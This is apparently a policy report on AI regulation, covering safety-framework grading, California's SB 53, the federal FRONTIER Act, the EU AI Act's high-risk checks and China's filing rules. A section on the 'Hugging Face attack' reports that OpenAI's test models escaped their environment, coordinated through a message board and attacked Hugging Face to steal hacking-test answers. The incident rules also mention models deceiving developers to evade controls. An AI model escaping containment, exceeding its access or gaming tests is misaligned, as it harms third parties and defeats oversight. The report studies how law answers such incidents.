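The scores measure how much an outsider can verify, not how well the companies behaved. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and kept quiet about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. But a government that relies on promises needs some way to know whether companies are keeping them.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each framework was to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, when Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies'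 Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries.

The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could have closed much of the gap by adopting what a competitor already did. Most companies had not stated a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said clearly when they would pause development. These criteria go beyond the Seoul text, so a company could score low without breaking a promise. The researchers also work for an organisation that promotes stricter risk management.

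Some companies fell short of the Seoul commitments. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

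A company can also change its promise. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It removed that pledge in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone made little sense while competitors continued, and promised more public reporting on risks instead. The change illustrates a weakness of voluntary restraint, which puts a careful firm at a greater disadvantage when its rivals don't join in. A law that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country. California has turned part of the Seoul promise into a legal duty by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks.

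Ordinary businesses overestimate their own compliance. In a 2024 survey for Australia's National AI Centre, 78 per cent of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly. The researchers judged from the businesses' reported practices that only 29 per cent were.

A legal duty does not guarantee compliance either. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for the bias audits required by New York City's hiring law and found audit reports from only 18. The law applies only if a hiring tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. The researchers therefore could not tell which of the other 373 were breaking the law. A mandatory rule that is weakly enforced and easy to avoid may change behaviour no more than good guidance does.

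### How guidance gains force

Defenders of guidance reply that customers, insurers and courts can penalise firms that ignore it. Governments can do the same as buyers. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers for some contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, an otherwise voluntary certificate for basic computer security. Figures from insurers suggest that organisations with its controls make 92 per cent fewer claims, though firms that seek the certificate are probably more careful to begin with. The requirement reached some suppliers but did not make the scheme common across the economy. In a 2025 government survey, only about 3 per cent of businesses reported following it.

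Private contracts can work the same way. IMDA advises firms that they should demand information about what AI agents can do and how they handle data when buying them. A large customer can refuse to buy without this information, while a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Legislatures can reward companies for following guidance without requiring them to. Texas did this in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. The defence also gives companies a reason to keep records of their compliance.

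Insurers could charge careful firms less, but so far some have chosen not to cover the risk. Since January 2026 the American company Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurance policies, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that excludes this harm has no reason to check how a client tests its systems. The exclusion may still make the client more careful, since the client would have to pay for any damage.

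Negligence depends on whether a firm took reasonable care, and guidance can help a court decide what was reasonable. Breaking an advisory rule in Britain's Highway Code, for example, is not an offence, but by statute a court may take the breach into account when deciding who was to blame for a crash. Courts can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned their crews of a storm, although few other owners had fitted radios.

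AI guidance does not yet have a comparable record in court. The tribunal decided the Air Canada case without relying on any.

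## Disclosure and audit in California and in the FRONTIER Act

Disclosure and audit laws are stricter than voluntary guidance but let AI developers release models without prior approval. They can require developers to publish how they manage risk, report serious incidents, and admit independent auditors. California adopted publication and reporting requirements in September 2025 in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which also forbids large developers to violate their published safety plans. In July 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would add audits and let the federal government stop a dangerous model.

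### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was stricter. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. From 2026, it would also have needed a yearly independent audit. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The developer would not have needed official approval for a release, but the state could have sued it for misjudging the risk.

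Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their report of June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the new bill "much narrower" and lists what legislators removed to reduce opposition. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed protections for contractors who report dangers. They also limited some types of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not require developers to prevent misuse by others.

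### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore does not cover a biased hiring tool.

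A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten matters, including how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The law doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

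Developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, and can do so on the day of release. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any such assessment for models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

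Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
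- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

SB 53 also protects employees from punishment for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer on another team who notices a problem must rely on the state's general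 whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking and may not cover a danger that breaks no law.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a false statement, or breaks its own framework. That maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of any large developer's annual revenue. The same clause sets no penalty for smaller developers, although they must also publish reports and disclose incidents.

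### The Carnegie review

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published a review of SB 53 that Scott Singer led. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) finds that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed were documented within a year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. It calls the law "a critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

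The review also finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow much faster. Important open choices include which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

The review is mainly a guide to implementing the law, so it is weak evidence of whether the law has made AI safer. Some of its writers also have ties to the law. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group whose report shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic, which supported the bill.

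### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a long discussion draft that covered frontier models as well as matters such as layoffs. Seven weeks later they introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before.

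| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

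A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that has raised and spent several billion dollars but sells almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier.

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. Suppose the framework promises to test every model's hacking skills but sets no level at which the company would hold a model back. If the company ran the tests, it would pass the audit. To address this weakness, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would require the largest developers to hire a verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

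That organisation would see unredacted records and report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the organisation would have another seven to say whether the response is enough. The developer could reject the advice and still release its model. But if the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its internal use, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day.

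Under the bill, precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could permit large dangers. For example, a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $10 billion. The calculation also requires a probability of catastrophe, which no one can yet estimate reliably for a new model.

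Several rules are meant to keep examiners independent. The yearly auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Verification organisations would have to disclose their funding and prove their independence to get a licence, and would lose it if they missed serious failures in models they had assessed. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether they were still independent.

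The developer would still choose and pay its examiner, as Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs for the FAA. The bill also shields licensed verification organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few firms might take on the work without this shield, since one claim could bankrupt them, but the shield leaves losing the licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

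Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights would count even if nobody was hurt. The penalty would be $1 million for each day of a violation, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The details below about the New York and Illinois laws come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which appeared before Illinois's governor signed the bill.

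| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 | Enacted in 2026 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
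| Filing on the company's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act would displace most of these rules. It would bar states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. The June draft would have blocked a wider range of state laws, but only for three years, while the bill's restriction has no end date.

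The FRONTIER Act would also stop a state from moving on to licensing, because its section on audits covers any requirement that a developer obtain "approval" before training or releasing a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. The sponsors left out the draft's whistleblower protections. California's whistleblower protections would probably remain in force, because they concern what employees may disclose rather than what developers must disclose.

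### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue that governments don't yet know enough to write good approval rules. Ziosi and colleagues write that early rules may entrench methods that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that mandatory incident reports narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and can settle disagreements about which risks are real. A future licensing body would need this kind of record, much as the FAA relies on accident data.

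Disclosure also avoids wrongful refusals. A developer can publish its transparency report at the moment of release, so the law need not delay a useful model. AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The FRONTIER Act is slightly weaker in this respect because an emergency order could stop a safe model by mistake, though only for a limited time unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

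### The case against it

A company can satisfy SB 53 with a weak plan because the law sets no minimum standard. Researchers who graded companies' frameworks in 2025 gave them low scores. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company risks a penalty for breaking a precise commitment but not for omitting one.

ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Nolan (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and said that the wording of its published framework had been ambiguous. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had to publish the framework,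 but OpenAI had also written the disputed wording.

Incident reports are also limited because they arrive after something has gone wrong. This is a serious problem for the catastrophes SB 53 addresses, though it matters little for small failures that everyone can learn from.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI had given them. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI realised that its tests were responsible, KQED reports.

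SB 53 did not reveal the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state could perhaps have argued that the models had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, but it would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI thinks it "far from clear" whether any of the three state laws required a report. The amendment that limited some categories to incidents with actual harm may have excluded the attack. Wiener told Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that California should have kept SB 1047. That bill would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because it covered a model acting on its own when this clearly raised the risk of critical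 harm.

The FRONTIER Act would probably also have required a report, treating the attack as a "loss of control", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The 72-hour reporting period would have started only when OpenAI had reason to connect the attack with its models. By then Hugging Face had already ended the attack, so a report could have warned other developers but not Hugging Face.

Auditors might have done more. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the attack. A verification organisation with access to the company's records could have found the earlier escapes and recommended tighter controls. But it would have had to know where to look, and OpenAI itself was slow to recognise what its models had done.

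Approval before release would not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Only a rule about testing or training could have applied. SB 53 nominally covers this stage, since a large developer's framework must address the risk that a model in internal use will evade oversight, but it lets the developer choose the safeguards.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued the company. He blames a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

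In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a 2025 law it had once opposed. Legislators introduced several bills on the subject on 7 December, including AB 1, which Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) describes as building on SB 53. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports a proposal to place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

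## The EU AI Act's checks on high-risk systems

California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks from the largest models. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also covers everyday uses of AI such as hiring. A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU will have to test it, document it and declare that it meets the law's requirements, usually without an outside check. In July 2026, days before most of these duties were due to start, the EU postponed them.

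### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act bans uses in the highest of its four risk tiers, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that make realistic nude images of real people without their consent. It also imposes transparency duties, which require chatbot makers, for example, to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. Most AI systems should fall into the lowest tier, as *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) noted of the original proposal.

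A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. It qualifies if it is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on passengers would probably qualify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, excludes features that serve only convenience or efficiency, such as software that only shortens the wait for a lift, unless their failure would endanger someone.

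A system can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking tools as examples.

The provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can argue that a listed use poses no significant risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four grounds, any one of which is enough. In hiring, they might cover software that does one of the following:

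- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard format
- improving work that a person has finished, such as polishing a recruiter's letter
- finding patterns in past decisions, such as a recruiter's unusually low marks, without replacing or influencing the recruiter's assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them

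None of these grounds applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or performance at work. A tool that scores applicants does this. Vendors also can't avoid the high-risk classification by having a recruiter approve the scores, since human involvement alone does not change it, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

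A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons, register the system and show the reasons to the authorities if they ask. The Commission had proposed to drop the registration requirement, but legislators kept a shortened version. Without registration, officials would have no list of companies that had exempted themselves.

Borderline cases are common. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, examined 106 business systems against drafts of the Act. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent not, and could not classify the other 40 per cent. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, with examples, but did not release even a draft until May. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that consultation on the draft ran until 23 June.

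### A hiring tool from risk assessment to sale

A vendor whose tool ranks job applicants will have to start with risk management. Under the steps on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, it must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. One foreseeable misuse is an employer choosing managers with a tool built to select warehouse staff. The vendor must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and keep the assessment up to date for as long as the tool is in use.

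The data used to train and test the tool must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. If an employer's past recruits were mostly men, a tool trained on their records may favour men. The vendor must look for such bias and correct it. This can require information about ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Act lets the vendor use this information if no other data, including artificial data, would work, but the vendor must delete it after correcting the bias.

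The vendor then assembles a technical file that explains how the tool works, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests. The tool must automatically log its operation, and the vendor must give employers instructions that explain its limits. A vendor that rents its model from a larger developer needs a written agreement about the information and technical access the developer will provide. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule.

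The tool's design must also allow human oversight. A recruiter must be able to understand its limits, reject its ranking and stop it. The employer must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority, and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

Next the vendor assesses its own work, a procedure called internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and checks the technical file against the rules for high-risk systems. A quality management system is a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The vendor also confirms that it developed the tool as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and enters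 the tool in a public EU database. It can start selling without waiting for an official reply.

After the sale, the vendor must monitor how the tool performs and normally report any serious incident within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count even if nobody is physically harmed. The vendor must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. For systems that keep learning in use, changes are exempt if the vendor planned and documented them in its first assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The FDA similarly lets device makers plan updates in advance. National authorities can demand the file, test the tool and order the vendor to withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the lower of the two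 applies.

The Act sets no maximum level of bias. Suppose the tool recommends 90 per cent of qualified men and 70 per cent of qualified women. The vendor must reduce the risk of bias as far as technically feasible and judge the remaining risk acceptable, but an authority or a court may later disagree with that judgement.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, cited the regulation of medical devices as a warning. The Commission had insisted that makers reduce risks "as far as possible" without considering cost. Makers didn't know where to stop, and some consultants advised them to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the AI Act to allow open judgements about what is reasonable. The final text partly does this, since it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design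 or by giving users information.

### Product safety law and harmonised standards

The method comes from EU product safety law. Until the 1980s, European governments tried to agree on detailed technical rules for each type of product, which could take years. In 1985 they decided that laws should set only essential requirements, such as requiring that toys not choke children, and that standards bodies should work out the details. The EU revised this system in 2008 and now calls it the New Legislative Framework.

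Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company can prove compliance in another way, but if it follows a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The company would then know which tests to run and what to put in its technical documentation. Type approval for cars also relies on detailed technical rules, but there an authority checks that a car model meets them before it goes on sale.

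This works well for toys, because engineers can measure whether a part is small enough to swallow. A standard for hiring tools would have to address questions such as how large a difference between men and women is tolerable, which is partly a political judgement. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect standards bodies to significantly influence how much risk companies accept. Industry experts often dominate these bodies, and groups that represent workers or job applicants have fewer people and less money to take part.

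The standards are also late. In 2023 the Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) describes one of them, the new EN 18228, which turns the Act's duty to manage risk into a structured process. Without standards, a vendor can still declare that its tool complies, but it has to decide for itself what the Act's general terms require.

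### Where an outside body must be involved

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to assess products against EU law. Of the eight listed areas, only biometrics can require assessment by a notified body. The biometrics area covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions from their bodies.

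| System | Who assesses it before sale | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and other uses in seven of the eight listed areas | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if police or immigration officers will use the system | 2 December 2027 |
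| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

When a notified body is involved, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical file, and keeps auditing the provider after approval, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. It can also request further tests and access to the training data. If it is not satisfied, it refuses the certificate and the provider may not sell the system.

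When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it justified relying on self-assessment by pointing out that few outside auditors yet had experience with AI. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, though Parliament or the member states can block the change. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Mökander and colleagues thought the internal checks needed stronger safeguards, and wanted the Act's vague concepts turned into verifiable criteria.

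The capacity of notified bodies is a constraint. By October 2022, companies had filed 8,120 applications under the EU's stricter new rules for medical devices, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then extended its deadlines by several years to prevent shortages. It now lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if the bodies meet certain conditions. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

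Certification by an outsider can also fail. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. An AI developer could show an auditor good procedures and orderly documentation while selling a system that doesn't match them.

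### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Since August 2025, they have had to document new models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, are presumed to pose "systemic risk", such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. Their developers must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

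A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework and to send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because it gives no presumption of conformity, but developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance if the Commission judges it adequate.

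The AI Office can't make a developer wait for permission to release a model, and most of its powers apply after release. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The law that postponed the high-risk duties did not change the rules for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes.

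That law also extended the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model, and to AI built into very large online platforms. If OpenAI sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would normally supervise it, whereas a national authority would supervise a start-up's hiring tool built on the same model. Where the Act requires an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for assessing the systems under the AI Office's supervision.

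### The argument for making high-risk AI unlawful by default

Under the Act, a hiring vendor must have evidence that its tool complies, but officials may never read that evidence. In *From Transparency to Justification*, the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) proposed a stricter approach called "unlawfulness by default". A developer would assess its own system and, if the risk was high, ask a regulator for approval before launch. The regulator would presume the system unlawful until the developer proved otherwise.

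In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) turned this into a proposal for licences. A provider would have to show that its system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. The provider would also publish its justification, or at least a summary, so that outsiders could challenge it. They regard the Act as a "timid" first attempt at such a regime.

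Malgieri and Pasquale argue, in part, that regulators have far less money and information than the companies they supervise, so the companies should have to produce the evidence. Large companies can also treat fines as a cost of doing business. And a late ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. As an example, they note that Italy's 2023 action against the companion chatbot Replika distressed users who had come to depend on it.

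A licence could also allow one use of a technology and forbid another. Researchers found that people who searched Microsoft's Bing for information about Parkinson's disease moved their mouse with slight tremors that only software could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would let health care providers use such a signal for early diagnosis, but would refuse a licence to a company that wanted to discriminate against people who might be ill.

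The Act is legally closer to this proposal than it seems. Selling a high-risk system that doesn't meet the requirements will already be unlawful, and the provider will have to keep proof of compliance. A licence would add an official who decides before the sale whether the system complies. That would help most with harms that victims can't see, such as an unfair rejection by a hiring tool. But the official, like the vendor, would have to decide how much bias is acceptable, and Malgieri and Pasquale leave for later work the question of what resources a licensing body would need. They suggest starting with the largest companies or with systems that affect more than a million people, and charging fees to pay for the reviews.

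### What compliance would cost

Small firms make the opposite complaint, that even self-declaration is too expensive. The available cost estimates date from 2021 and are based on the original proposal, so none reflects experience of complying with the Act.

The Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system that took €170,000 to develop, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Human oversight would cost users of the system a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year. A study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, gave a higher figure for all the requirements together of about €29,000 a year, or 17 per cent of the development cost, for a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

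These amounts leave out the quality management system. The CEPS study estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a start-up with a single €170,000 product, the quality system would cost more than the product. A company with 20 high-risk products would spend at most €16,500 per product on set-up. Medical device makers already need such a system, but many vendors of hiring tools don't have one.

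The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used these figures to argue that a firm with €10 million in sales could face a bill of up to €400,000. It put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers from CEPS objected that it had applied the 17 per cent figure far too widely. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. appliedAI's results suggest the share could be higher, though its sample was not designed to represent the whole market.

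The EU responded to the complaint in the 2026 amendments. Small and medium-sized firms can now use a shorter form for the technical file and a simpler quality management system, which was previously open only to the very smallest firms. Companies slightly above that size get some of the same relief. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), each country must also have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, in which companies can test systems under official supervision. This relief reduces the fixed costs that weigh most on small firms without exempting them from testing. One reason to keep the testing, given by Malgieri and Pasquale, is that a start-up that scores students can do serious harm even if it employs few people.

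### The postponement

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. The Commission proposed a delay that November in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

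The European Union gave two main reasons for delaying the high-risk rules: the standards were late, and many member states had not yet set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what the rules required, at a higher cost than legislators had expected. The amending law also took AI in machinery out of most of the Act and told the Commission to write equivalent rules under machinery law. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes that change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

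More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions had opposed the wider package, which also proposed changes to privacy law, calling it a historic retreat on digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but were concerned about the delay because AI was spreading quickly. The official reasons for the delay are more convincing for companies that were waiting for standards than for governments. Governments had one year, until August 2025, to appoint their authorities, and many failed to do so, which became one of the reasons for postponing the law.

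Applicants keep some protection in the meantime, because laws on discrimination and privacy still apply to hiring tools. But the delay also exempts more systems from the new duties. A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid major improvements afterwards, since it could then go on selling the tool to private employers indefinitely without meeting the new duties.

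## China's filing requirement for generative AI services

China requires companies to test a public chatbot and file the results with the government before launching it. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also enforces the country's internet censorship. Officials try the product themselves and can withhold the filing number until they are satisfied, whereas most vendors of high-risk systems in the EU will be able to sell once they have signed their own declaration.

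### Who has to file

The requirement comes from rules that the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. An earlier draft would have required an assessment of every generative AI service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

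The narrower wording has made little difference. The rules do not define "public opinion properties", and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) finds that in practice the requirement covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and models accessed through a programming interface (API).

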